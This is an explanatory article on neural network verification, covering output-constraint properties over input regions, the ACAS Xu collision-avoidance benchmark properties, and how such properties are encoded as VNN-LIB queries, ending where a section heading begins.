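# Reachability and safety properties of neural networks: what an output constraint over an input region guarantees

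## What does it mean for a network's output to satisfy a constraint over a region of inputs?

Neural network verification is the study of methods that aim to prove what a trained network can and cannot output. The most common statement in the field is that every input in a given region produces an output that meets a stated constraint. For a network that advises one aircraft how to avoid another, the region might contain every encounter in which the other aircraft is far away and slow, and the constraint might be that the network's penalty score for "no manoeuvre needed" stays below a fixed number. A proof then covers all such encounters, including those that were never simulated.

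Researchers call a statement of this form a safety property or a reachability property. "Safety" and "reachability" have older, broader meanings in computer science and control engineering, and a reader who assumes those meanings can easily think a proof establishes more than it does. The term "output-constraint property" is harder to misread, though it is clumsier.

### The network as a fixed function

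Once training stops, a network is an ordinary mathematical function f: the same list of numbers going in always gives the same list coming out. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, write it as a chain of layers. Layer i takes the list z_{i−1} from the layer before and computes

z_i = σ(W_i z_{i−1} + b_i),

where W_i is a matrix of weights, b_i is a list of constants and σ is the activation function, a simple nonlinear step. The input x is z_0, and the last layer's result is the output y = f(x). The usual activation function in this literature is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves a positive number alone and replaces a negative one by zero. Without some such bend, the whole chain would collapse into a single linear formula.

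Proving a network correct outright requires a mathematical definition of the correct output, which some tasks lack. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) compares the problem with proving that a program computes factorials, which is possible because mathematics defines the factorial. Nobody has a mathematical definition of a correct translation from English to Hindi, so nobody can prove that a network produces one. People can, however, often write down a constraint that any acceptable output must satisfy.

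### Region, constraint and counterexample

The input region X is the set of inputs that the property covers, usually a box with a lower and an upper bound for each input. The output constraint Y is the set of outputs that the property accepts, usually given by linear inequalities, C y ≤ d. Liu and colleagues allow slightly more general sets, where X may be any polytope (a region with flat faces) and Y may be a polytope or everything outside one. Restricting the sets to these forms loses little generality, since a finite collection of polytopes can approximate any closed and bounded region as closely as one likes.

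The reachable set is the set of all outputs that the network produces from inputs in the region:

f(X) = { f(x) : x ∈ X }.

The property is then the containment f(X) ⊆ Y. A counterexample is an input x* in X whose output f(x*) lies outside Y, and the property holds exactly when no counterexample exists. If f(X) ⊆ Y, every input in X has its output in Y, so there is no counterexample. If f(X) is not contained in Y, some y in f(X) lies outside Y, and any input in X that produces y is a counterexample. Xiang, Tran and Johnson (2017) express the same condition in *Reachable Set Computation and Safety Verification for Neural Networks with ReLU Activations* by saying that the network is safe if and only if the reachable set does not intersect the complement of the safe region.

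Proving the property requires accounting for every point of the region X, but a single input in X whose output violates the constraint is enough to refute it. Anyone can check such a counterexample by running the network once.

If the property holds for an input region X and an output set Y, it also holds for any region inside X and any set containing Y. A proof is therefore more informative when X is larger and Y is smaller. If X is empty, for example because someone entered a lower bound above the upper one, every constraint holds because there is no input that could violate it.

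Local robustness, the best-known property in the field, also has this form. It requires that a classifier's answer stay the same under small changes to an input. Liu and colleagues take X to be all inputs within a distance ε of some x_0, and Y to be all outputs in which the desired label scores higher than every other label.

### A network small enough to solve by hand

Consider a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1. It has two hidden units,

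h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1),

and its output is their sum, y = h1 + h2. When x1 is at least as large as x2, h1 equals x1 − x2 and h2 is zero. When x2 is larger, the roles swap. Either way y = |x1 − x2|, the distance between the two inputs.

Two numbers between 0 and 1 never differ by more than 1, so y lies between 0 and 1. Every value t in that interval occurs, since the input (t, 0) gives y = t. So the reachable set f(X) is exactly [0, 1].

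We will use two properties as test cases. "y ≤ 1.5" holds over the region because the largest output is 1. "y ≤ 0.8" fails because, for example, the input (1, 0) gives y = 1. Every input pair whose values differ by more than 0.8 is a counterexample. These pairs fill two triangles at the corners (1, 0) and (0, 1) of the input square, which together cover 4% of its area.

With several outputs, a reachable set can have a less convenient shape. Suppose the network returned h1 and h2 separately. Each ranges over [0, 1], but at least one of them is always zero, so the reachable set is an L made of two line segments rather than the full square. The constraint h1 + h2 ≤ 1 holds everywhere on the L but fails at other points in the square, such as (1, 1), so knowing only the separate ranges of the two outputs is not enough to prove it.

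### Why tests do not add up to a proof

Suppose a tester divides the input square into 25 equal cells and runs the network at the centre of each, where each input is 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. The largest output is 0.8, at (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), so all 25 tests satisfy y ≤ 0.8, but the property is false over the whole square. Random points do somewhat better, but fifty of them still miss both triangles of counterexamples about 13% of the time. For y ≤ 0.99, the counterexamples occupy only one ten-thousandth of the square, and a thousand random tests miss them about 90% of the time.

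More tests lower the risk without removing it, because the region contains infinitely many points and each test covers only one. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), who presented an early solver for such problems in *Reluplex*, note that earlier certification work on an aircraft collision-avoidance system ran 1.5 million simulated encounters. They judge this insufficient to prove that a network has no faulty behaviour. Discussing European certification guidance in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) likewise argue that no finite test set can certify correctness over a complete and potentially large input space.

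If the inputs can take only finitely many values, testing all of them can prove that the network satisfies the constraint. Christensen and colleagues do this for small collision-avoidance networks by testing every point of a discrete grid. They note that the result certifies only the grid points, not the continuous space between them.

Tests can, however, become part of a proof when combined with a fact about the space between them. In the small network, moving either input by some amount changes y by at most that amount, a limit that no amount of testing could have established. Every point of the square lies within 0.1 of a cell centre in each coordinate, so its output exceeds a tested output by at most 0.2. The largest tested output was 0.8, so y ≤ 1.0 everywhere. With this limit, the same 25 tests that failed to reveal that "y ≤ 0.8" was false now prove "y ≤ 1.5". Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska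 (2018), in *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, build a general method on this idea using a Lipschitz constant, a number that limits how fast the output can change as the input moves.

### What "reachability" means

"Reachability" can refer to several different questions about a network and a set S of outputs. The small network, whose reachable set is [0, 1], is enough to distinguish three of them.

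| Set S | Does some input give an output in S? | Do all inputs give outputs in S? | Is the reachable set equal to S? |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 0.8] | yes | no | no |
| [0, 1] | yes | yes | yes |
| [0, 1.5] | yes | yes | no |
| [1.2, 1.5] | no | no | no |

Sälzer, Alsmann and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying And Interpreting Neural Networks using Finite Automata*, use "output reachability" for the existential question of whether some valid input produces an output that meets the specification. To rule out misbehaviour, they have the specification describe the unwanted outputs, so the desired answer is that no such input exists.

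A network satisfies an output constraint over an input region when every input in the region gives an output in a specified set. This is the same as saying that no input in the region gives an output outside the set. For example, "every input gives y ≤ 0.8" is true exactly when "some input gives y > 0.8" is false. The two kinds of claim are easy to confuse. Sälzer and colleagues define a network as satisfying an output reachability property when a suitable input exists, but in their theorem the network satisfies the property when an automaton that accepts precisely those inputs accepts nothing, which means that no such input exists. To interpret a verdict of "satisfied" or "reachable", a reader first needs to know whether the set contains the good outputs or the bad ones.

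*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) defines the verification of output reachability as checking the equality f(X) = Y. This requires every input in X to produce an output in Y, and every member of Y to be the output for some input in X. A safety requirement needs only the first condition, which is much weaker. For example, whether y stays at or below 1.5 does not depend on whether the network ever outputs 1.2. The survey calls the first condition alone the "interval property", with Y a convex set. Its "reachability" is therefore a different problem from the one that most verifiers solve.

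Reachability can also mean computing a range of values rather than answering a yes-or-no question. Ruan and colleagues compute the lowest and highest values, to within a chosen error, of a quantity that depends on the network's outputs. Because the functions are continuous, the quantity also takes every value in between if the input region is connected. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) similarly defines reachability as finding the largest and smallest values of a single output over an input set.

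This version is closer to the containment question than it looks. Suppose Y consists of the outputs that satisfy the inequalities c_k · y ≤ d_k for k = 1, 2, and so on. For each input x, let

v(x) = the largest of the numbers c_k · f(x) − d_k.

The value v(x) is the largest amount by which x violates any of the inequalities, and it is zero or negative when x violates none. The property holds exactly when the maximum of v over X is at most zero. That maximum is −0.5 for "y ≤ 1.5" and 0.2 for "y ≤ 0.8", so it also gives the margin by which the property holds or fails. Liu and colleagues point out that ReLUs can compute a maximum, since max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b. A ReLU network with v added at the end is therefore still a ReLU network, now with one output. Isac and colleagues prove more generally that questions about any combination of linear conditions on inputs and outputs, joined by "and",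 "or" and "not", reduce to asking whether the maximum of a single output reaches zero.

Control engineers also use "reachability" to mean that a system arrives at a goal within a time limit. Suppose x1 is the position of a cart on a one-metre track and x2 is the position of its charging station, so that y is the distance between them. Whether the cart arrives within ten seconds depends on its motor and on the commands it receives along the way, and the small network's function f describes neither. Such a requirement applies to a network together with the machine it steers, over many evaluations.

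### Safety and liveness

Leslie Lamport introduced the terms "safety" and "liveness" for computer programs in 1977. Safety means that nothing bad happens, for example that two processes never write to the same file at once. Liveness means that something good eventually happens, such as a process getting a file it has asked for.

Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider later defined safety and liveness precisely. They treat a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states (a program that stops repeats its last state forever) and a property as the set of runs it allows. If a run breaks a safety property, it does so at an identifiable point, and nothing that happens afterwards can repair it. No finite part of a run is enough to show that it breaks a liveness property, because the good event may still happen later. Every property of runs is a conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property.

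"The program eventually answers" is a liveness property. Adding a deadline of ten milliseconds makes it a safety property, because once that time has passed without an answer, the run has failed for good. Likewise, the requirement that the cart arrive within ten seconds is formally a safety property of the cart's motion, although it sounds like a promise of something good.

An ordinary program is fully correct if it stops (liveness) and its result meets its specification when it does (safety). Albarghouthi describes networks as graphs without loops, in which each node computes its value from the nodes before it. Even a recurrent network, which textbooks draw with a loop, unrolls into a loop-free graph whose length depends only on the length of the input. A single evaluation of a network therefore always stops after a number of steps that can be counted beforehand, so we only need to check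 safety, which means that no input in X gives an output outside Y.

An output-constraint property is a safety property in Lamport's sense, which doesn't require any connection with danger. For example, "y ≤ 1.5" is a safety property of a network that subtracts two numbers. Authors also disagree on the narrower usage. Ruan and colleagues call a network safe around an input when every input in the surrounding region receives the same label. Albarghouthi and most others call this robustness.

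### The ACAS Xu networks

The standard example in this field comes from aircraft collision avoidance. Large commercial aircraft carry TCAS, which warns pilots of an impending collision and tells them how to avoid it. ACAS X is a family of successors to TCAS, and ACAS Xu is the variant for unmanned aircraft. Its designers model an encounter between two aircraft as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to new situations with certain probabilities and costs. They solve the model on the ground and store the results in tables. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) describes one table for each of the five possible previous advisories, each covering nearly 90 million encounter states. In flight, the system finds the table entry nearest to the current state and picks the advisory with the lowest expected cost.

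Such tables are too big for onboard computers. Christensen and colleagues report that a horizontal table already cut down by a factor of about 180 still exceeds 2 GB, while a recent flight management computer has 512 MB of memory. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) describes networks meant to solve this problem by approximating the table of scores. Katz and colleagues report that the resulting 45 networks take up less than 3 MB in total.

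Seven quantities describe an encounter. Two of them, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation and the previous advisory, only select which of the 45 networks to use: nine values of the time, combined with five previous advisories. The chosen network then takes the other five as its inputs:

- ρ, the distance from the system's own aircraft (the "ownship") to the other one (the "intruder");
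- θ, the angle to the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading;
- ψ, the intruder's heading, relative to the ownship's heading;
- v_own, the ownship's speed;
- v_int, the intruder's speed.

Each network has six hidden layers with 300 ReLUs in all, and five outputs, one score for each advisory: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. "Weak" means a turn of 1.5 degrees per second and "strong" a turn of 3. The advisory with the lowest score wins. (Some descriptions of ACAS X reverse the sign and choose the highest value. The networks use the lowest.)

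In this design, a region that is a box over the five inputs represents a family of encounters. The constraint "the advisory is clear of conflict" becomes four linear inequalities, each requiring one rival score to be higher than the clear-of-conflict score. The constraint "the advisory is not clear of conflict" requires at least one rival score to be lower, so the outputs that satisfy it are those outside a polytope, which is why Liu and colleagues allow that shape. Katz and colleagues checked ten properties of these networks, including that one network advises "strong right" when an intruder is near and approaching from the left.

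Katz and colleagues call the 45 networks "real-world" and describe them as intended to run on board aircraft, but the networks are research objects that imitate the tables of an early prototype. The standards for ACAS Xu itself date from December 2020. They are RTCA's *DO-386 Volume 1 & 2* (2020) in the United States and, in Europe, a EUROCAE standard whose second volume, *ED-275 Vol. II* (2020), is the algorithm description. The scope note for the ACAS Xu algorithm description in GlobalSpec's standards catalogue refers to the optimisation of lookup tables. Boniol and colleagues write that certified tables hold the exact decision logic "used in operation", and they treat the networks as approximations of it. Christensen and colleagues still call ACAS X a future system in August 2026 and see the memory problem as an obstacle to putting it into service. The two papers disagree about how far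 deployment has come, but both place the reference logic in the tables, and neither describes the 45 networks as flying. Showing that a property holds for one of the networks therefore doesn't show that it holds for the tables, which someone would have to check separately.

Boniol and colleagues compared five of the networks with the tables, state by state. The networks agreed with the tables in 92% to 99% of the states where the table gives "clear of conflict", but in only 57% to 70% of those where it calls for a turn. The 2018 compression paper had reported that the networks performed as well as the original table in simulation. Both findings can be true, because a simulation measures how encounters end, and a weak left turn in place of a strong one may still keep two aircraft apart. But the disagreement is concentrated in the states where the system has to act, and a single average accuracy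 would hide this because "clear of conflict" takes up so much of the table.

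## How is such a property written as a query that a program can answer?

A verifier needs the property in a fixed notation, which by convention describes a counterexample. To check that every input in X gives an output in Y, the user writes the query "the input lies in X and the output lies outside Y", and the verifier searches for an input that satisfies both conditions. If it finds one, it reports "sat" and returns that input as a counterexample. If it proves that none exists, it reports "unsat" (unsatisfiable), and the property holds.

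By convention, a query describes a counterexample to the property, because the standard query languages cannot express "for every input". A query in these languages is a formula with unknowns, and the verifier searches for values that make the formula true. The user negates only the output constraint and leaves the input region unchanged. Negating the region as well would describe inputs that the property does not cover.

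### The query for "y ≤ 1.5"

VNN-LIB is the standard language for such queries. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, set out the grammar of its current version. For the small network with inputs x1 and x2 between 0 and 1 and output y = |x1 − x2|, the property "y ≤ 1.5" becomes the following query (the line numbers are not part of it):

```
1  (vnnlib-version 2.0)
2  (declare-network f
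3    (declare-input X real [2])
4    (declare-output Y real [1]))
5  (assert (>= X[0] 0.0))
6  (assert (<= X[0] 1.0))
7  (assert (>= X[1] 0.0))
8  (assert (<= X[1] 1.0))
9  (assert (> Y[0] 1.5))
```

Line 1 gives the version of the language. Lines 2 to 4 declare a network, f, whose input X is a list of two numbers and whose output Y is a list of one. The number type `real` lets the verifier treat the network as a function on exact real numbers, although a computer will run it with rounding. Lines 5 to 8 state the input region. Positions count from zero, so X[0] is x1 and X[1] is x2. The operator comes before the two values it compares, so `(<= X[0] 1.0)` means x1 ≤ 1. Line 9 negates the output constraint. A satisfying input must meet all five assertions at once.

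The network's weights are stored separately from the query, normally in an ONNX file, and the user tells the verifier which file stands for f. Roy and colleagues say the separation is deliberate, because it lets people verify the same file they will later run.

Since y never exceeds 1, no input satisfies line 9 and the other constraints together, so the correct answer is "unsat". With 0.8 in place of 1.5, the answer is "sat", and the verifier might return X = (1, 0).

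If someone instead writes the wanted constraint, `(<= Y[0] 1.5)`, on line 9, the answer is "sat", perhaps with the input (0, 0). This shows only that at least one input satisfies the constraint. The answer would also be "sat" for "y ≤ 0.8", which does not hold for every input in the region, so a user who takes "sat" to mean success would be misled. In their rules, the organisers of the field's yearly competition therefore interpret every specification as the definition of a counterexample (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026). Some higher-level tools let the user write the property without negating it. The language of DNNV, for instance, has the words `Forall` and `Implies` for this purpose.

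### How "and" and "or" swap

Suppose the property is 0 ≤ y ≤ 1.5, which consists of two inequalities joined by "and". An output breaks it by being too low or too high, so line 9 becomes

`(assert (or (< Y[0] 0.0) (> Y[0] 1.5)))`.

This is De Morgan's rule from logic: "not (A and B)" equals "(not A) or (not B)", and "not (A or B)" equals "(not A) and (not B)". Negating an output constraint made of m inequalities that must all hold gives a query with m alternatives. The user can also split this query into m queries, one for each alternative, and the property holds only if all of them are unsatisfiable.

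In the competition, a specification is a list of alternatives, each a list of conditions that must all hold. Inputs are specified the same way, so a region can consist of several boxes.

### The ten ACAS Xu properties

The ten properties that Katz and colleagues checked have become the standard examples. In the table, τ is the time in seconds until the aircraft lose vertical separation. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

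| No. | Encounter | Required of the network | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower than the ownship | "Clear of conflict" scores at most 1500 | All 45 |
| 2 | As in 1 | "Clear of conflict" does not have the highest score | The 36 whose previous advisory is a turn |
| 3 | Intruder directly ahead, moving towards the ownship | Not "clear of conflict" | 42 |
| 4 | Intruder directly ahead, moving away, slower than the ownship | Not "clear of conflict" | The same 42 |
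| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left | "Strong right" | Previous "clear of conflict", τ = 0 |
| 6 | Intruder far away | "Clear of conflict" | Previous "clear of conflict", τ = 0 |
| 7 | Large vertical separation | Neither strong turn | Previous "clear of conflict", τ = 100 |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, after "weak left" | "Clear of conflict" or "weak left" | Previous "weak left", τ = 100 |
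| 9 | Intruder nearby, after "weak right" | "Strong left" | Previous "weak right", τ = 5 |
| 10 | Intruder far away | "Clear of conflict" | Previous "strong left", τ = 20 |

To write the queries, let y0 to y4 be the scores for clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right.

**A bound on one score.** Property 1 covers every encounter with

ρ ≥ 55,947.691 feet, v_own ≥ 1145 feet per second, v_int ≤ 60 feet per second.

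The two angles are free, so the intruder may be in any direction and on any heading. The constraint is y0 ≤ 1500, so the query needs only one output assertion, the negation y0 > 1500. The property caps the score of "clear of conflict", but lower scores are better, so another advisory may still score lower and be selected.

**An advisory that must not be chosen.** Property 3 covers

1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980, v_int ≥ 960.

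Angles are in radians, so the intruder is within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead and flying almost exactly the opposite way. The aircraft close at more than 1900 feet per second and would meet in less than a second. "Clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score, so a counterexample is an encounter in which it does:

y0 ≤ y1 and y0 ≤ y2 and y0 ≤ y3 and y0 ≤ y4.

All four inequalities have to hold together, so the user can write them as four assertions with no "or". Property 4 has the same output part. Property 2 reverses the inequalities, because its counterexample is an encounter in which y0 is the highest score.

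**An advisory that must be chosen.** Property 5 covers

A query can specify the input region as bounds on each input variable: 250 ≤ ρ ≤ 400, 0.2 ≤ θ ≤ 0.4, −3.141592 ≤ ψ ≤ −3.141592 + 0.005, 100 ≤ v_own ≤ 400, and 0 ≤ v_int ≤ 400.

"Strong right" has to beat all four rivals, and one successful rival is enough to break the property. The query therefore needs a disjunction:

`(assert (or (<= Y[0] Y[4]) (<= Y[1] Y[4]) (<= Y[2] Y[4]) (<= Y[3] Y[4])))`

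Properties 6, 9 and 10 follow the same pattern, and so does local robustness, where a counterexample is an input that the network assigns to any other class. For a classifier with a thousand classes, the "or" has 999 branches.

Properties 7 and 8 combine these forms. A counterexample to property 7 is an encounter in which strong left or strong right has the lowest score, which gives two alternatives of four inequalities each. Property 8 allows two advisories, weak left and clear of conflict, so in a counterexample neither has the lowest score. Written out directly, this means that some other score is lower than weak left's and some other score is lower than clear of conflict's, an "and" of two "or"s with 16 combinations. But if neither permitted advisory has the lowest score, one of the other three does, and its score is lower than both of theirs. The query therefore needs only three alternatives,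 one each for weak right, strong left and strong right. The one for weak right is "y2 < y1 and y2 < y0".

The bounds are often much narrower than the one-line descriptions suggest. Property 6 is meant to require that a network advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is sufficiently far away. Its region covers distances from 12,000 to 62,000 feet and nearly all speeds, but it leaves out intruders within 0.7 radians (about 40 degrees) of straight ahead, which makes it a union of two boxes, one on each side. It also fixes the intruder's heading to within 0.005 radians of directly opposite, less than a thousandth of the full circle, so an intruder 50,000 feet away on a crossing course is outside the region. Property 3 excludes some headings that are nearly head-on. Headings run from −π to π, so ψ = 3.12 and ψ = −3.12 differ by less than three degrees, but only the first satisfies ψ ≥ 3.10.

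Some conditions in the descriptions do not appear in the input region. For example, the region of property 7 covers essentially every input the network accepts. Its condition of "large vertical separation" enters only through the choice of a network with τ = 100, and the bounds would be the same for any other network.

### Choices that change the meaning

**Units.** Two versions of the ACAS Xu networks are in circulation. MathWorks' *Explore ACAS Xu Neural Networks*, a software tutorial, explains that one takes feet, radians and feet per second directly, while the competition's version expects the user to rescale each quantity first, by subtracting a constant and dividing by another. For the distance, the scaled value is (ρ − 19,791.091) / 60,261. Applied to property 1, the published constants give:

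| Quantity | Physical units | Scaled units |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | ≥ 55,947.691 | ≥ 0.6 |
| v_own | ≥ 1145 | ≥ 0.45 |
| v_int | ≤ 60 | ≤ −0.45 |
| Score for "clear of conflict" | ≤ 1500 | ≤ about 3.99 |

The figure of 55,947.691 feet is 0.6 in scaled units, which suggests that Katz and colleagues chose the region in those units and converted it to feet afterwards.

Mixing scaled and unscaled units in a query can leave the input region empty, so that a proof guarantees nothing about the network. For example, scaled angles lie between −0.5 and 0.5, so no input satisfies both the unscaled bound ψ ≥ 3.10 from property 3 and the usual scaled upper limit of 0.5. The verifier correctly returns "unsat", but it would also return "unsat" for the opposite property. Running the query without its output assertion exposes the mistake, because the result should be "sat" whenever the region contains any input.

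That check does not catch a wrong unit in the output constraint. If someone leaves the threshold of property 1 at 1500 for the scaled network, the input region is still correct, but the constraint now allows scores up to about 561,000 in the original units, so the resulting proof is valid but practically useless.

One remedy is to keep the property in physical units and make the conversion part of the specification. CAISAR, a platform for specifying and verifying neural networks, has a version of property 1 that does this. That version converts the network's inputs back to physical values, states the distance and speed conditions on those values, and compares the converted score with 1500.

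VNN-LIB refers to inputs and outputs by position, so a mix-up between two advisories isn't visible in the file. When Katz and colleagues describe the system, they list weak right second and strong right third, but their appendix defining the properties puts weak left second and weak right third. VeriVITAL's *ACAS Xu Collision Avoidance*, a tutorial for a verifier, also puts weak left second among the outputs. Anyone who took the first list as the output order would write "strong right" as Y[2], the third output, which is the score for weak right.

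The network file names are also easy to misread. The MathWorks tutorial says that the two numbers in a file name stand for τ and then the previous advisory, but its own example uses the reverse order. In that example, the file numbered 3 and 2 is for the third advisory, "weak right", and the second τ value, 1. A user who followed the stated order would check property 10 on a network for a previous advisory of "strong right" and τ = 10, instead of "strong left" and τ = 20.

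MathWorks also multiplies the outputs by −1, so that the highest score marks the chosen output and standard classifier functions work. It therefore restates Property 1 as requiring a score of at least −1500 for "clear of conflict", and every "lowest" in the other properties becomes "highest".

Copying errors can be harder to see than any of these. For property 4, Katz and colleagues give the intruder a speed of 700 to 800 feet per second, whereas MathWorks gives it 0 to 400. Both ranges fit the description, an intruder ahead that is slower than the ownship, but no encounter falls in both, so a proof of one version is no evidence for the other.

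The negation of "y ≤ 1.5" is the strict inequality "y > 1.5". If the user writes "y ≥ 1.5" in the query instead, outputs equal to 1.5 also count as counterexamples, and an "unsat" answer proves the slightly stronger claim y < 1.5. The two queries give different answers only when the largest possible output equals the bound. In the small network, "y ≤ 1" is true, so the query with y > 1 is unsatisfiable, but the query with y ≥ 1 has the solution (1, 0).

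Many users write the version with equality anyway, partly because of limits in the tools. Katz and colleagues leave strict inequalities out of their description of the solver, though they note that extensions of the underlying method can handle them. Nearly a decade later, one of the tools that Ladner and colleagues evaluated still could not read strict inequalities.

If two advisories share the lowest score, what the aircraft does depends on the code that picks between them. Such code commonly takes the first one in the list. A tie between strong right and weak right would then go to weak right, violating property 5, and a tie between "clear of conflict" and any other advisory would go to "clear of conflict", violating property 3. The queries above therefore use ≤ in both cases to count a tie as a violation. This cautious choice can produce a false alarm when scores are tied, but it cannot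 hide a bad advisory.

Katz and colleagues did not apply properties 3 and 4 to the three networks with a previous "clear of conflict" and a τ of 60 seconds or more. They give no reason, but with at least a minute before vertical separation is lost, "clear of conflict" may well be acceptable advice even when another aircraft is straight ahead. They also tested property 2 on only 36 networks. The competition's benchmark runs the first four properties on all 45 networks, which brings its total to 186 queries, compared with 171 pairs of property and network in the 2017 definitions. A counterexample to one of the extra 15 correctly answers the competition's query but does not violate the original definitions.

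### Constraints that depend on the input or are not linear

So far the output constraint has been the same for every input in the region, but often it should depend on the input. Suppose the small network has to satisfy y ≤ x1 + x2. It does, since |x1 − x2| is never more than x1 + x2 when both inputs are non-negative. But no fixed limit on y expresses this constraint, because the permitted output shrinks to zero as the inputs do.

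One solution is to carry the inputs through to the output layer. A skip connection, which is a link that bypasses the layers in between, delivers x1 and x2 unchanged to the end of the network, where an extra linear layer computes

z = y − x1 − x2.

The property becomes z ≤ 0, a fixed constraint on the new output.

The competition's LinearizeNN benchmark works this way. Its network steers a taxiing aircraft on the basis of camera images, with a second network attached that generates the images. The combined network has four inputs: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two numbers that stand for variation in the surroundings. The people who built it had approximated the controller by a set of linear formulas, each valid in its own part of the input space, and wanted to confirm that the approximation was close enough. For each formula the requirement is

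A x + b + U_lb ≤ f(x) ≤ A x + b + U_ub,

where A x + b is the linear prediction and U_lb and U_ub are the permitted errors below and above it. They added a skip connection and a linear layer, so that the limits no longer depend on x.

The same method works for nonlinear constraints, but the extra layers have to compute more. The ml4acopf benchmark uses a network that predicts a good operating state for a power grid from the demand at each point. A valid state has to balance the power flowing in and out at every junction and keep each line, generator and voltage within limits. The equations for alternating current contain products, sines and cosines, and VNN-LIB has no trigonometric functions. The benchmark's network therefore includes a second component that computes how much the predicted state violates each constraint. The query only has to compare those violations with a tolerance.

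If a requirement has the form g(x, f(x)) ≤ 0, one adds layers to the network that compute v(x) = g(x, f(x)) and looks for an input with v(x) > 0. This reduces the query to a simple threshold, but the verifier now has to handle the operations in g, such as sines and products, as well as ReLUs. Adding layers also makes mistakes harder to find. If someone gets a sign wrong in a power-balance equation, the query file still contains an ordinary threshold, and one would have to inspect the added layers to see that the property has changed. CAISAR 2.0 automates part of this work by generating the extended network file for certain patterns.

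A table can also specify a constraint that varies with the input. Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall (2025) point out in *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* that ACAS Xu already has a full specification in its lookup tables. One can require that, over any set of encounters, the network gives only advisories that the table gives somewhere in that set. If the set is a small box, this is an ordinary output-constraint property with a list of permitted advisories, like property 8. This requirement covers all of the desired behaviour, while the ten properties cover only a few parts of it, but checking it takes a very large number of queries.

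### From VNN-LIB 1.0 to 2.0

The first version of VNN-LIB borrowed its notation from SMT-LIB, an older language for general-purpose logic solvers. A query contained only assertions, in which, by convention, variables beginning with X were the network's inputs and those beginning with Y were its outputs. Roy and colleagues find four faults in this version.

The language had no official grammar, so the developers of each verifier wrote their own reader, and the readers accepted incompatible variants. In practice, what the language could express depended on the verifier, and accounts of it differ. Ladner and colleagues write that version 1.0 lacked linear arithmetic, while Roy and colleagues write that version 2.0 keeps version 1.0's arithmetic operations.

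It also assumed a single network with one input list and one output list. To compare two networks, users first had to merge them into one file. Roy and colleagues object that nobody deploys the merged file, and that merging prevents a verifier from reusing what it has computed about one copy when it analyzes the other.

Users also had no way to specify the number type in a query. Deployed networks compute with rounded floating-point numbers, while many verifiers treat them as if they computed with exact real numbers. Finally, no document defined what queries meant mathematically, so nobody could prove that a verifier, or a tool that generates queries, handled them correctly.

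Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, announced the replacement on 14 December 2025, and the paper by Roy and colleagues followed in May 2026. Roy and colleagues define a query as the question of whether, given the network files, some assignment of values to the inputs makes every assertion true. They also wrote the whole definition in Agda, a language in which a computer checks that definitions and proofs are consistent.

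ONNX, the format of the network files, has no formal definition and keeps changing. Roy and colleagues therefore list what a network format must supply, such as its number types and the function that each file computes, and define VNN-LIB in terms of that list. A new version of ONNX then does not require a new version of VNN-LIB. However, the same query can mean slightly different things under two versions of ONNX, so a complete record of a verification has to state the versions of both VNN-LIB and ONNX.

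The type in each declaration now determines whether the query accounts for rounding. If the small query uses `float32` instead of `real`, it concerns the 32-bit numbers that the computer produces. With `real`, the user accepts that rounding may make the answer wrong for the running program. A query that compares values of different types is invalid.

Version 2.0 also gives access to values inside the network. In the small network, at least one of the hidden units h1 and h2 is always zero. To check this, the user adds a line to the declaration, between the input and the output, that gives the hidden layer a name:

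`(declare-hidden H real [2] "relu_out")`

"relu_out" is the label of that layer's output in the ONNX file. The query then has `(assert (> H[0] 0.0))` and `(assert (> H[1] 0.0))` in place of line 9, and it is unsatisfiable.

Several networks can appear in one query, each with its own declaration. The user can mark two of them as the same network, for properties that compare its outputs on two inputs, or as networks with the same structure but different weights. Constraints that depend on the input no longer need a skip connection either. The example above becomes

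`(assert (> Y[0] (+ X[0] X[1])))`.

Products are allowed too, but sines and cosines are still missing, so the power-grid benchmark would need its extra component even now.

A verifier does not have to support every feature of the standard. The standard includes a command for reporting which features a program supports, and the VNN-LIB project collects these reports in a public database. In the 2026 competition, all 24 benchmarks in the main track were available in versions 1.0 and 2.0 of the language, and tools used version 1.0 when they could not read something in version 2.0. Four of the six benchmarks in the additional track existed only in version 2.0, including two built on the ACAS Xu networks. Ladner and colleagues plan to drop version 1.0 in 2027.

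## How does a verifier decide the query?

A ReLU network is linear wherever none of its ReLUs switches. If each ReLU's input is known to be positive ("on") or not ("off"), the verifier can replace the unit with its input or with zero. The query then becomes a linear program, a problem made only of linear equations and inequalities, which standard solvers handle quickly. But many ReLUs are usually on for some points in the input region and off for others. With n such ReLUs, there are up to 2^n combinations of on and off, each with its own linear program.

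For the small network, let z = x1 − x2, so that h1 = ReLU(z), h2 = ReLU(−z) and y = h1 + h2. Two units allow four combinations of active and inactive, but only two matter, one for each sign of z. The 300 ReLUs of an ACAS Xu network allow about 2 × 10^90 combinations. Nearly all of these match no input, but a verifier that tried them one by one could not finish in any practical time.

### Why no method is fast on every query

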